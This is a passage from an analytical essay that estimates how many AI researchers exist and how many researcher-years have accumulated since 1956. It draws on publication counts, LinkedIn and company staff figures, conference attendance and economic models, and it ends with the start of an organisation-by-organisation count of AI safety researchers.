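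The error can be large. Imagine a field with 100,000 members, of whom 20,000 publish often and 80,000 publish rarely:

| | Frequent authors | Occasional authors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance of being on the first list | 60% | 10% | |
| Chance of being on the second list | 45% | 7.5% | |
| Expected on the first list | 12,000 | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| Expected on the second list | 9,000 | 6,000 | 15,000 |
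| Expected on both | 5,400 | 600 | 6,000 |

The totals are the same as in the first example, so the formula again gives 50,000, but this field is twice that size. The usual 95% interval is only about 800 people either way, because it accounts for chance but not for the error from the false assumption.

The remedy is to estimate each group separately. The formula gives 12,000 × 9,000 / 5,400 = 20,000 for the frequent authors and 8,000 × 6,000 / 600 = 80,000 for the occasional authors, both correct. In practice, an analyst would have to sort people by something that predicts how often they publish, such as seniority or type of employer. Some differences would remain within each group, so the estimate would still be too low, but by less.

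Other errors make the estimate too high. If the analyst misses a tenth of the people on both lists because their names are spelled differently, m falls from 6,000 to 5,400 and the estimate rises to about 55,600. Using lists from different specialities can also inflate the estimate. A computer vision conference and a language conference share few authors because their subjects differ, and the formula would give a very large estimate from that small overlap. Two general AI lists avoid this problem, so an estimate based on them seems more likely to be too low than too high. People who never publish do not appear on any list, so the method cannot count them.

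### Growth since 2023

Most of these errors would do little harm to an estimate of growth if they stayed the same from year to year. Since about 2023 that has become harder to assume. The number of people who publish in a given year is

authors = papers × (authors per paper) / (papers per author)

so the number of papers can rise because more people write them, because each person writes more, or because teams get smaller.

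Language models may let researchers write papers faster. If 200,000 people each appear on two papers a year, with four authors per paper, they produce 100,000 papers. If they each appear on three, they produce 150,000. Someone who measured the field by counting papers would conclude that it had grown by 50%, even though the number of researchers had not changed.

Counting authors instead of papers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose AI researchers publish at random times, at an average rate of one paper a year. About 63% of them will publish in any one year. If the average rises to 1.5, the share rises to 78%, and a one-year headcount grows by 23% even though there are no new researchers. With a three-year window, the same change raises the headcount by only 4%, which is another reason to prefer a longer window.

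Larger teams also inflate a headcount, because they include people who do a small part of the work and would not previously have been listed as authors. Each adds one to the headcount but perhaps a twentieth of an FTE. Hao and colleagues find that scientific teams have been getting larger, although AI papers in the natural sciences average about 5.6 authors, compared with 6.9 for other papers.

These sources contain little direct evidence of how much language models have raised output. Hao and colleagues report that scientists who use AI publish three times as many papers a year as those who don't, but much of this gap seems to reflect which scientists take up AI. Among scientists with similar early careers, those who started using AI in their third year were publishing only 9.6% more by their tenth. Most of the AI users were using older kinds of AI to do research, not language models to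 write it up.

The overall counts show no surge up to 2024. Stanford HAI's count of AI publications rose by 6.3% that year, less than its average annual growth since 2013, and Dongbi's fell by 13%, from 17,074 to 14,786. Databases are often incomplete for the most recent year, so the true figures may be somewhat higher. These counts also don't cover 2025 or 2026, and writing tools have improved a great deal since 2024.

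Conference submission counts are available sooner for those two years, but they include the same paper each time its authors submit it. If authors resubmit every rejected paper until a conference accepts it, and conferences accept 25% of submissions, each paper is submitted four times on average. If the acceptance rate falls to 20%, the average rises to five, and total submissions rise by a quarter without any additional papers. Conferences' share of AI publications also fell from 37% in 2013 to 24% in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The number of conference papers rose from about 37,000 to 62,000 over that period, or less than 5% a year, while all AI publications grew by nearly 9% a year. Stanford HAI notes that papers often appear in an online repository before a conference or journal publishes them, so part of that gap may close later.

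The kinds of researchers that the broad definitions include are also changing. Hao and colleagues find that the share of natural scientists using AI began to grow faster some time after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. A broad count of AI researchers may now include a biologist who uses a language model to sort her data, though her work is much the same as before.

Asking researchers how long they have been in the field gives a check on growth that doesn't depend on counting papers. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years. If a field grows at a steady rate and nobody leaves, half its members joined within the last doubling time, so a median of five years implies growth of 14.9% a year. Accounting for people who left, and for respondents who had previously worked in other areas of AI, would lower this estimate. However,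 the survey only reached people who had already published, so it missed the newest researchers, and true growth could be somewhat faster.

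## Counting researchers inside companies

Author counts miss company staff who don't publish, and those people now do much of the work behind the leading AI systems. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counts for 2025, 87 came from companies alone and one from academics alone. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba account for 42.

Companies also disclose less than they used to. In 2020, about half of notable models came with open training code. In 2025, developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the number of parameters, the size of the training dataset or the length of training for several of the largest recent models. Such companies may still publish lists of contributors, but they have little reason to let their staff describe their methods in papers.

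Analysts have therefore turned to professional profiles, mostly on LinkedIn, and to companies' own staff figures. Profiles include people who never publish, but they are less reliable than staff figures because people write their own. Staff figures, however, rarely separate researchers from other employees.

### From 10,000 to 300,000

In 2017 Element AI, a Montreal startup that sold AI services, estimated that fewer than 10,000 people in the world had the expertise to create machine learning systems. The media and recruiters repeated the number widely. Roca (2019), in *Identifying AI talents among LinkedIn members*, notes that even a European Commission policy centre used it in a paper on AI strategy. It wasn't clear where the number came from until 2018, when Element AI explained that it had searched only for people active at academic AI conferences in the previous seven years, according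 to *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?*, a Bloomberg article in IndustryWeek.

Element AI based its new 2018 estimate mainly on LinkedIn profiles. It looked for people who had earned a PhD since 2015, mentioned a technical term such as "deep learning" or "computer vision", and had coding skills in tools such as Python or TensorFlow. It found about 22,000, of whom about 3,000 were looking for work. Including people with earlier PhDs raised the number to at most 90,000. Element AI also estimated that about 5,000 people were publishing and presenting at conferences.

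BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration* gives the opposite date condition, a PhD awarded no later than 2015, so that candidates would have some work experience. This fits the numbers badly. Dropping the condition would have added only people who finished between 2016 and early 2018, and there would have to be 68,000 of them (some 30,000 a year), three times as many as in all earlier years together. Under Bloomberg's version, about 7,000 people a year had qualified since 2015, and the other 68,000 were everyone with an older PhD.

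The Chinese internet company Tencent had published a much higher estimate in December 2017, of 200,000 to 300,000 researchers and industry practitioners. A year later, Diffbot, a Silicon Valley company whose software extracts facts from web pages, found 720,325 people with expertise in machine learning, according to Xconomy's *Diffbot's A.I. Engine Draws Global Map of Machine Learning Expertise*. Diffbot's count was higher even though machine learning is a narrower field than AI.

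| Estimate | Who is counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Element AI, 2018 | People publishing and presenting at AI conferences | about 5,000 |
| Element AI, 2017 | People active at AI conferences over seven years | under 10,000 |
| Element AI, 2018 | LinkedIn members with AI terms, coding skills and a PhD since 2015 | about 22,000 |
| Element AI, 2018 | The same, with a PhD from any year | at most 90,000 |
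| Tencent, 2017 | Researchers and industry practitioners | 200,000–300,000 |
| Diffbot, 2018 | Professionals with machine learning expertise | 720,325 |

Counting researchers through LinkedIn profiles instead of conferences raised the estimate from under 10,000 to 22,000 by including people at companies who never present their work. The effect of the switch was larger than this increase, because the LinkedIn search that produced the 22,000 estimate excluded everyone with an older PhD and the conference search did not. Including people with older PhDs accounted for the entire increase from 22,000 to 90,000.

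Tencent's method is less clear, but its figure includes practitioners, and presumably many people without a PhD. That alone could explain the remaining gap. In Zeki's data for 2025, about 42% of American AI authors and inventors have a PhD. If the same was true worldwide in 2018, 90,000 people with a PhD would imply a total of about 214,000 people, within Tencent's range. The two companies may have disagreed mostly about whom to count. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that "AI expert" has no commonly accepted definition. CSET's comparison of Tencent's 300,000 with Element AI's 22,000 overstates the disagreement because it uses the narrower of Element AI's two LinkedIn figures.

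Element AI acknowledged that its sources were mostly Western and in English, and that its method might not work for countries such as China and Japan. Its global figures are therefore probably too low. The company also had a commercial interest in a low number, since customers who believe that only Google and Facebook can hire AI experts are more likely to pay an outside firm. Its chief executive, Jean-François Gagné, said the aim was to persuade governments and universities to train more people. The incentive is a reason for caution, but Element AI itself published the estimate of 90,000, nine times its earlier figure.

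Later editions of Element AI's report show how a change of method can look like growth. The 2019 edition counted 22,400 conference authors, more than four times the 5,000 counted the year before, but it covered 21 conferences instead of three (Element AI, 2019). According to VentureBeat (2019), the number of authors across a consistent set of conferences rose by only 19% from 2017 to 2018, and by 36% from 2015 to 2018. The increase since 2015 works out to about 11% a year.

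The LinkedIn count rose by 66% in a year, from 22,000 to more than 36,000. Gagné attributed the rise to public and private investment in AI. Companies may have been hiring faster than the number of authors was growing, but people may also have added AI to their profiles because employers were looking for it. Element AI (2020) widened the search again to cover more technical roles, so the counts in the three editions are not directly comparable.

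### Errors in profile data

Roca worked for Microsoft and LinkedIn and could search LinkedIn's whole member database. He found that some members list fashionable skills without any training or work experience in them. A search for "machine learning" also returns recruiters, sales staff and public speakers whose work relates to AI but who don't build it.

To remove them, he trained a classifier on job advertisements, which describe jobs more consistently than members describe themselves. He trained it to separate advertisements for AI practitioners from those that mentioned AI but were for other jobs, such as account manager or recruiter. It made eight mistakes on 2,858 test cases, an accuracy of 99.7%. But the test cases were also advertisements, so this figure doesn't show how accurate the classifier is on profiles, where people exaggerate. An advertisement for a sales job usually has "sales"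 in the title, whereas a member who once took an online course may use the title "machine learning engineer".

Roca kept only members whom the classifier rated at least 95% likely to be AI practitioners, a threshold he calls arbitrary. He gives no world total. He wanted a clean sample for comparing countries and accepted that the threshold would exclude some practitioners.

Uneven coverage of countries is a larger problem for a world total. Roca's 44 countries include Malta and Cyprus but not mainland China, India, Japan or South Korea. LinkedIn's standard labels for skills and job titles also work best for profiles in English. Scaling up from the countries with good data requires a guess about China, which can easily affect the total more than any improvement to the classifier.

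Profiles are also out of date. If people take six months on average to add a new job, the count will be about 8% too low in a field that grows by 19% a year, and 39% too low at a company that grows by 170% a year, as Anthropic recently has. People who leave AI and don't update their profiles cause the opposite error, but at a fast-growing company newcomers far outnumber them.

A more recent count by the European think tank interface shows that much of the AI workforce is not involved in research. It divides a sample of 1.6 million people in 31 countries into non-technical staff, software developers and specialists in deep learning, the method behind most current AI systems. South Korea has one of the most specialised workforces, with specialists making up 27% of its AI workers. If 27% is close to the maximum for any country, the sample contains at most about 430,000 specialists. Some work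 at universities, and many of the others must be applying known methods to their employers' problems.

### Staff at the leading developers

Company figures avoid most of these errors, at least for a few large employers. A March 2026 Reuters story in *The Indian Express*, "OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026", cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had 4,500 staff. Reuters could not verify the report. If hiring has gone to plan, the number is now much higher.

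Anthropic's figure is better because the company gave it in the registration statement for its stock market listing. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that the workforce grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026. It multiplied by 5.6 in 21 months, or by 2.7 a year.

Comparable figures for Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek are harder to find. Many Google and Meta employees don't work on AI, so the companies' total staff numbers can't be used. Epoch AI, which collects staff counts from company statements and the press, uses the count for a company's main AI division where there is one. It warns that this isn't a fair comparison with OpenAI. OpenAI's total includes its lawyers and recruiters, while the people who do those jobs for Google DeepMind may be counted as Google employees. Some of Google's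 AI work also happens outside its AI division.

Outsourcing also affects the totals. In March 2026 xAI was advertising 27 jobs in human data, where people label examples for training, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were advertising none. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, infer that xAI prefers to keep this work in-house. If so, its staff count would include people whose counterparts at other companies are contractors.

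Statutory accounts are another source of staff counts. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's British subsidiary employed an average of 110 people that year, at a cost of about £2.3 million each. But that count covers only one legal entity in one country, and the average cost doesn't show how many of the staff are researchers.

Job advertisements offer a hint about the split. Denain and Hutcheson classified the jobs that the companies were advertising in early March 2026:

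| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 4,500 (March 2026) | 5,300 (September 2026) |
| Research, share of open jobs | 7% | 12% |
| Sales and related, share of open jobs | 28% | 31% |
| Staff in research, if the shares match | about 300 | about 600 |
| Staff outside sales, if the shares match | about 3,200 | about 3,700 |

The last two rows give only limits on the number of researchers. Open jobs reflect the people a company wants to hire rather than its current staff, and Denain and Hutcheson warn that one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. Both companies did mostly research before they had much to sell, so researchers are probably a larger share of staff than of open jobs. The final row is certainly too high, since it includes accountants and lawyers.

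Suppose half of Anthropic's 940 staff at the end of 2024 were researchers, nobody left, and 12% of the people hired since then have been researchers. The company would now have about 990 researchers, or 19% of its staff. The number of researchers would have doubled while the whole workforce grew more than fivefold. A forecaster who used total staff to measure research effort would estimate growth of 170% a year instead of 53%.

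### Researchers and engineers

The people who fall between each company's two limits are mostly engineers, and many of them do research. Anthropic, for example, was hiring for a team that builds environments for training models and manages outside suppliers. Working out what kind of environment will teach a model something new counts as research under the OECD's definition, but negotiating with a supplier doesn't. The same person may do both in a day, and her title could be "research engineer", "software engineer" or "member of technical staff". Two companies with identical staff and work could therefore report very different numbers of researchers.

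Asking what share of their working time staff spend on research would be better than asking for their job titles. If a company has 200 full-time researchers and 1,000 engineers who spend 30% of their time on research, it has the equivalent of 500 full-time researchers. Counting job titles gives 200, and counting all technical staff gives 1,200.

These shares are probably changing. According to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that its AI system Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and that engineers were spending more of their time directing and reviewing this work. If an engineer uses the time she saves to decide which experiments to run, she becomes more of a researcher without changing jobs, though reviewing code isn't itself research. If the research share of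 the engineers' time at the example company rose from 30% to 50%, the company would gain 200 full-time equivalents in research without hiring anyone.

### How many company researchers there are

By the limits above, OpenAI and Anthropic together have between 900 and 6,900 researchers, and 26 of the 87 notable models that companies released in 2025 were theirs. If other companies that build notable models have as many researchers per model, all these companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have between 3,000 and 23,000 researchers. This assumption is crude, because Google's researchers also work on many things besides notable models, while a small Chinese developer may need far fewer people per model.

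Most companies with AI researchers never release a notable model, so the total for all companies must be larger. Element AI found 90,000 people with a PhD and the right skills in 2018, including academics. If a third worked for companies, there were 30,000 company researchers that year. This is a reasonable lower limit for today because it excludes later growth and everyone without a PhD. Growth of 11% a year, the rate for conference authors from 2015 to 2018, would bring it to about 70,000 in 2026. If half of interface's 430,000 possible specialists work for companies and all of them do research, the upper limit is a little over 200,000.

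The number of company researchers worldwide could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 30,000 to 200,000, with about 70,000 as a central guess. The lower half of the range seems more likely, since many people with deep learning skills use them to build products.

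## Building a series back to 1956

Each of the counts so far covers a short part of the field's history. Publication figures go back to 1965, but they count papers rather than researchers, and most headcounts date from after 2010. To estimate total researcher-years since the field began, a forecaster has to join several series that measure different things and guess where no series exists.

### The early decades

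In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues asked for funding for ten people to study artificial intelligence at Dartmouth College for two months the following summer, which is about 1.7 researcher-years of work.

Attendance at one meeting undercounts the people working on AI in 1956, because some of them did not attend. niplav (2025), a pseudonymous author who entered an estimate of all AI research to date in a contest for rough calculations, assumed 10 to 12 attendees and multiplied by four or five to get 40 to 60 researchers. The multiplier is a guess, but a much better estimate would probably require checking the payrolls of the few laboratories involved.

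Society membership is a limited guide to the size of the field in the following decades. The main American AI society, now called the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was founded only in 1979, and members of such societies don't have to do research. If half of a society's members are researchers in one year and a third are ten years later, membership will have grown about 4% a year faster than the number of researchers.

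Conference attendance data has similar gaps. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) first met in 1969, but the attendance series for large conferences in the AI Index (2018), an early edition of Stanford HAI's yearly report, starts in 1984. IJCAI also met only every other year until 2014. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) uses the mean of the years on either side for each year without a conference. If 5,000 people came in one year and 3,000 came two years later, the series shows 4,000 for the year between. This makes IJCAI easier to compare with yearly conferences, but it makes a sudden drop look gradual.

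The attendance series begins after the first "AI winter" ended, so it could show only the second. AI winters were periods when funding fell and enthusiasm faded. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, date them to 1974–1980 and 1987–2000, and note that some people end the second around 1993.

Attendance and membership probably exaggerate a downturn. When AI is fashionable, companies send staff to conferences to find out about it, and when they stop, attendance falls even if no researcher has left the field. But Muehlhauser and Sinick's figures show the number of AI papers at least doubling every five years from 1965 to 1995, a period that includes the first winter and most of the second. Improving database coverage explains some of this growth, and papers appear a year or more after the work. Still, the winters seem more likely to have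 slowed the field's growth than to have greatly reduced its size.

### Attendance since 2011

The modern figures are much better. According to AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance* (2019), six large conferences had 27,396 attendees in 2018, and attendance had grown by an average of 21% a year since 2011. The six were AAAI's conference, IJCAI, NeurIPS and ICML (both on machine learning), CVPR (computer vision) and ICRA (robotics). AI Impacts left out IROS, another robotics conference with 2,678 attendees in 2017, for lack of a 2018 figure. Six smaller conferences had a combined total of only 4,754 attendees.

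Attendance grew by a factor of 3.76 from 2011 to 2018, so the six conferences must have had about 7,300 attendees in 2011. The same six had about 59,400 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's figures, so growth slowed to an average of 11.7% per year from 2018 to 2025.

Much of the later growth came right at the start. Four conferences in 2019 drew more people than all six had in 2018, and they have grown slowly since:

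| Conference | 2019 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 13,500 | 26,380 | 11.8% |
| CVPR | 9,227 | 9,380 | 0.3% |
| ICML | 6,400 | 8,000 | 3.8% |
| IJCAI | 3,015 | 2,370 | −3.9% |
| All four | 32,142 | 46,130 | 6.2% |

The 2019 figure for NeurIPS was an advance estimate, but a small error in it would not change the picture.

The size of a single conference can reflect the popularity of one approach for decades, which makes it a misleading measure of the whole field. IJCAI appeals to forecasters who want a long series because it is one of the few conferences with figures back to 1984. But it has shrunk since 2019, and hardly anyone would say that the field has. The 2018 edition of the AI Index already found little growth at conferences on symbolic reasoning, an older approach in which programs manipulate explicit rules and facts. Researchers moved to other methods and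 conferences.

Attendance also rises for reasons that have little to do with the number of researchers. Element AI's figures implied that the number of authors at a consistent set of conferences grew by about 11% a year from 2015 to 2018, roughly half the 21% a year by which attendance grew from 2011 to 2018. The periods differ, but recruiters, students and curious engineers probably account for some of the gap. Attendance can also lag behind the field's growth when venues are full. The 21% is best read as an upper limit on annual growth in the number of researchers from 2011 to 2018.

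### Joining series that overlap

Adding up attendance at every conference with available figures distorts growth whenever the list of conferences changes. Total attendance was 73,260 in 2024, according to the AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), and 101,120 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The total rose 38% partly because the 2025 figure includes ACL (language processing), ICCV (computer vision) and IUI (user interfaces), which the 2024 figure does not. Without them, the 2025 total is about 86,800 and growth is 18%.

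The usual solution is to chain the years together. For each pair of neighbouring years, the analyst compares only the conferences with figures for both:

S_t = S_(t−1) × (Σ a_(i,t) / Σ a_(i,t−1))

S_t is the joined series in year t, a_(i,t) is attendance at conference i in that year, and both sums run over the same conferences. A new conference joins the comparison in its second year, so its first appearance doesn't count as a sudden expansion of the field. From then on, it affects the series only through its own growth.

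Chaining understates growth when a new conference takes people away from the old ones, because the series includes the old conferences' losses but never the new one's first-year gain. ICCV also distorts year-to-year growth because it takes place only in odd years. The AI Index reports growth of almost 21.7% from 2023 to 2024, which implies about 60,200 attendees in 2023. If that number included ICCV, and if ICCV was as large in 2023 as in 2025, growth at the other conferences was about 40%. Comparing each year with the one two years earlier avoids this problem.

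Joining series of different kinds, such as society membership and conference attendance, requires a conversion factor. Suppose membership figures run from 1980 to 1995 and attendance figures from 1990 to 2025. If membership is about 2.5 times attendance in every year from 1990 to 1995, the analyst can divide the earlier membership figures by 2.5 and attach them to the attendance series. If the ratio instead falls from 3 to 2 over those five years, attendance is growing about 8% a year faster than membership, and no single factor fits every year. The analyst then has to decide which series follows the number of researchers more closely. A single year of overlap would not be enough to tell these cases apart.

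The year in which the series are joined is especially important because of online attendance. Conferences moved fully online in 2020, and attendance rose sharply because people no longer had to travel. Attendance at ICML spiked again in 2021, when it was also online. According to the AI Index, total attendance had returned to its pre-pandemic level by 2022.

Suppose an analyst links a series of attendance figures to a count of authors in 2020. Going online doubled attendance from 10,000 in 2019 to 20,000 in 2020, when there were 30,000 authors. The analyst therefore gets 1.5 authors per attendee, although a normal year would have had about three. Every earlier estimate based on attendance is then half as large as it should be, and growth between 2011 and 2020 looks about 8 percentage points a year too fast.

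It is better to skip 2020 and 2021 and compare 2019 directly with a later year, as the table of four conferences does. The recent totals still combine in-person and online attendance, though, and organisers find online attendance hard to measure. If a tenth of the attendance at the four conferences in 2025 was online and none of it was in 2019, in-person attendance grew by 4.4% a year, compared with 6.2% for total attendance. Attendance is also a weak guide to the size of the field in these years. If total attendance in 2022 was about the same as before the pandemic, it is much more plausible that fewer researchers were travelling than that the field did not grow for three years.

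### Computing jobs as a substitute

Official employment statistics avoid most of these joins, because governments have counted computing jobs for decades. Douglas and Verstyuk use American census data on "computer systems analysts and computer scientists" from 1970 to 2022. They wanted to explain long-run progress in AI with a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

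Y is AI output, such as the number of papers published in a year. K is the computing power available, L is the number of people in computing occupations and A is a measure of productivity. To calculate K, Douglas and Verstyuk convert American investment in computers into operations per second at each year's prices, add up the results and subtract depreciation. Doubling computing power raises output by 15%, since 2^0.2 is about 1.15, while doubling the number of people raises it by 74%.

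Douglas and Verstyuk took the exponents from income shares rather than from AI data. In a competitive market, economic theory implies that the exponent on labour equals the share of an industry's income that goes to its workers. For American research and development services in 2017, this share was 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for capital. Capital's share in the American economy as a whole is about 0.45. The formula then has one free number for each kind of output, the average level of A, which moves the predicted curve up or down without changing its slope.

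Using an exponent from elsewhere protects the model from overfitting, but research services include drug trials and engineering laboratories. AI research may not divide its income the same way, particularly now that AI companies spend so much on computing. Douglas and Verstyuk also point out that capital's share of the whole economy has risen over the decades. If the same happened in research, 0.2 is too high for the earlier years.

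The fit is fairly good by the usual measure, R², where 1 means a perfect fit:

| Output | R² | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 0.93 | 25 |
| Papers | 0.88 | 26 |
| Chess programs' ratings | 0.79 | 22 |
| Index of many AI benchmarks | 0.73 | 14 |
| Language modelling benchmark | 0.71 | 9 |
| Image classification benchmark | 0.66 | 12 |

These numbers are less impressive than they look. Almost any two quantities that grow steadily for fifty years will follow each other closely. If the logarithm of output rises in a straight line with slope g and the model predicts slope g′, then, with the averages matched,

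R² = 1 − ((g′ − g) / g)²

A model that predicts growth 35% too fast still gets an R² of 0.88, even though 35% is a large error for a growth-rate estimate.

#### Does labour grow?

Douglas and Verstyuk find that AI papers and patents have doubled about every ten years, while computing power has doubled about every two. They explain this five-to-one ratio with the exponent of 0.2. Computing power that doubles every two years grows at a continuous rate of 34.7% a year. Papers and patents growing at a fifth of that rate, or 6.9% a year, double every ten years.

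The explanation works only if the number of workers stays the same. The 0.8 exponent makes even modest growth in labour important:

| Growth in labour per year | Predicted doubling time of output | Yearly fall in A needed to restore ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 years | 0% |
| 2% | 8.1 years | 1.6% |
| 5% | 6.4 years | 3.8% |
| 8% | 5.3 years | 6.0% |

Labour did grow, though Douglas and Verstyuk show this only in a graph and give no rate. They write that it grew faster than employment in the whole economy and that its growth slowed substantially after 2000. Their fitted curves include this growth, but their explanation of the five-to-one ratio does not.

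Papers and patents are mostly above the predicted curve in the early years and below it in the last decade, as one would expect if labour growth made the prediction too steep. One way to repair the model is to let productivity (A) fall. If labour grew by 5% a year from 1970 to 2022, A would have to fall to about an eighth of its original level, so each researcher would produce far fewer papers for a given amount of computing power. Douglas and Verstyuk mention the opposite possibility, that research productivity has been growing exponentially, but their own figures for papers don't suggest this.

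#### Do the winters disappear?

In a footnote, Douglas and Verstyuk remark that the AI winters "do not seem like outliers" in their framework, but their data could hardly have shown a winter, because the series have only one observation per decade before 2000 and one per year afterwards. The 26 observations for papers are presumably for 1970, 1980, 1990 and every year from 2000 to 2022. All but the last year of the first winter falls between the observations for 1970 and 1980, so a collapse in 1975 followed by a recovery in 1979 would not appear in the data.

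The labour series also doesn't capture moves between AI and other computing work. A programmer who stopped working on expert systems in 1988 and moved to databases would still be in a computing occupation, so total computing employment could grow during an AI winter even as many people left AI.

#### Is AI a constant share of computing?

More generally, computing jobs and computing power include far more than AI, and Douglas and Verstyuk assume that AI's share of each has stayed constant. If it has, the overcount doesn't affect the growth rate.

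They themselves doubt that the assumption holds for computing power. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, had revenue equal to 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. They also cite estimates that the computing power used to train leading models doubled every six months between 2010 and 2022. If K grew that fast, the model would predict that output doubles every 2.5 years, close to the 2.5 to 3 years observed for the benchmarks. The prediction also fits patents, since Stanford HAI counts 3,866 AI patents granted worldwide in 2010 and 131,121 in 2024, a doubling every 2.8 years. It does not fit papers, which have grown more slowly.

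The share of computing workers who do AI matters even more because of the larger exponent. Muehlhauser and Sinick found that AI's share of computer science publications barely changed between 1990 and 2010, so assuming a constant share looks reasonable for those years. By 2024 that share may have doubled or even quadrupled. If the share of workers doubled over those 14 years, the number of AI researchers grew 5% a year faster than computing employment, or 10% a year faster if it quadrupled. Computing jobs are therefore a poor proxy for the number of AI researchers after 2010. The jobs data also cover only the United States, while much of the recent growth has been in China.

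#### Do steady wages mean steady quality?

Douglas and Verstyuk count every worker equally in every year. To justify this, they show that pay in the computing occupations has exceeded average pay by about the same proportion since 1970. They argue that, if wages reflect skill, the average skill of these workers hasn't changed in a way that would distort the calculation.

A constant pay premium doesn't establish that the average quality weight, q, stayed constant. If AI researchers made up 2% of the computing workforce and both their quality and their pay fell by half, average pay in computing would fall by just 1%, too little to notice on a graph. The premium also compares computing workers only with other workers. If the average American worker became more skilled over those fifty years, computing workers must have improved as well to keep the same premium.

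Demand affects wages too. If companies suddenly need many more programmers, they may hire less able people and still have to pay them more. The premium could then stay constant while average quality falls.

### Cumulative researcher-years

niplav's contest entry estimates total AI research by starting in 1956 and working forwards. It assumes 40 to 60 researchers at the start, growth of 8% to 15% a year in ordinary periods, between −5% and 10% in the winters, and 15% to 40% from 2012. Adding up the researchers in every year to 2025 gives a range of about 150,000 to 5.4 million researcher-years, with a mean of 1.7 million.

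The range is wide because errors in growth rates compound. Annual growth of 15% instead of 8% in the 44 ordinary years before 2012 makes the field 16 times as large, and growth of 40% instead of 15% over the next 13 years makes it another 13 times as large. None of these rates comes from data. The program, which an AI tool wrote from niplav's assumptions, also mistakenly leaves out the second winter when calculating the years from 1994 to 2011. As a result, with the middle value for each growth rate, the number of researchers nearly doubles in 1994 and falls by a third in 2012. The mistake adds only about 4% to the total, because most of the researcher-years come later.

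Working backwards from the present should be more accurate, because recent counts are better than early ones and most of the research is recent. The earlier sections suggest about 70,000 researchers in companies, and between 31,000 and 63,000 researcher-years from every 100,000 authors. Some company researchers are also authors, so 100,000 full-time equivalents in 2025 is a reasonable central guess.

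An estimate of 12% annual growth since 2010 lies between the 8.8% for publications and the 16% for attendance at the six large conferences. Before 2010, growth in the number of researchers has to be estimated from growth in publications, which assumes that the number of papers per researcher stayed the same.

| Period | Assumed growth per year | Full-time researchers in the last year | Researcher-years |
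|---|---|---|---|
| 1956–1965 | 6% | 85 | 700 |
| 1966–1995 | 14.9% | 5,400 | 41,000 |
| 1996–2010 | 8.4% | 18,300 | 165,000 |
| 2011–2025 | 12% | 100,000 | 763,000 |
| Total | | | about 970,000 |

The 6% for the first period is the growth rate that connects 50 people in 1956, the middle of niplav's range, to the 85 that the backward calculation gives for 1965. The two numbers are compatible, which is mildly reassuring because a backward calculation with badly wrong growth rates might easily have produced five or five thousand researchers in 1965.

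The total depends much more on the present size of the field than on its history. It is about 770,000 researcher-years if the field has grown 16% a year since 2010, and about 1.2 million if it has grown 8.8% a year. But the total would be three times as large if the field had 300,000 full-time researchers in 2025, and a third as large if it had only a third of the central guess. A range from 300,000 to 3 million researcher-years seems fair, with a central estimate close to a million.

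The AI winters hardly affect this total. The figures for 1988 to 1993 are poor, but if the field was only half as large in those years as the table implies, the total is too high by about 9,000 researcher-years, or 1%.

However, the early years matter more to a forecaster such as Davidson, who measures progress in percentage increases of the cumulative total. Going from 50 researcher-years to 970,000 takes about 14 doublings, and nearly 10 of them happened before 1996. Assuming 100 researchers in 1956 instead of 50 removes one doubling, as would halving the estimate for all the work done since.

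## The AI safety field, counted organisation by organisation

AI safety, the work of reducing the dangers of advanced AI, is a small enough field that one can try to list everyone in it, which is impossible for AI research as a whole. If there were about 100,000 full-time AI researchers in 2025, the latest count of technical safety researchers is about 0.6% of that total. One person can make such a count by visiting the website of every safety organisation they know of and noting how many people work there. A complete list would have no sampling error, but missing organisations, wrong staff numbers and disagreements about who belongs in the field still cause large errors.

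### The 2022 count

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) counts people working to reduce existential risk from advanced AI (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). The count excludes work on biased algorithms and self-driving car safety. It includes engineers and analysts as well as scientists, measured in full-time equivalents (FTEs). Technical work means machine learning and conceptual research on safety, and the rest is mostly governance and policy.

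He listed the organisations, estimated the FTEs at each with lower and upper bounds, and added up the columns. For staff numbers, he most trusted web pages that name an organisation's researchers, followed by people who worked there, author counts from papers and forum posts, and finally LinkedIn.

| | Lower bound | Estimate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 99 | 277 | 558 |
| Non-technical | 41 | 86 | 203 |
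| Total | 140 | 363 | 761 |

McAleese rounds the estimates to 300 and 100, which makes 400 in total, 10% more than his own sum.

The range of 140 to 761 is too wide in one respect. Adding up the lower bounds gives the right answer only if every estimate is too high at once. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the distance from the total to its bound would be

D = √(d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …)

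where each d is the distance between one organisation's estimate and its bound. That gives a range of about 290 to 470. But the errors can't be fully independent, since the same person applied the same idea of relevance to every organisation. The bounds also make little allowance for organisations he had never heard of, and McAleese says that the true figures could be higher for this reason.

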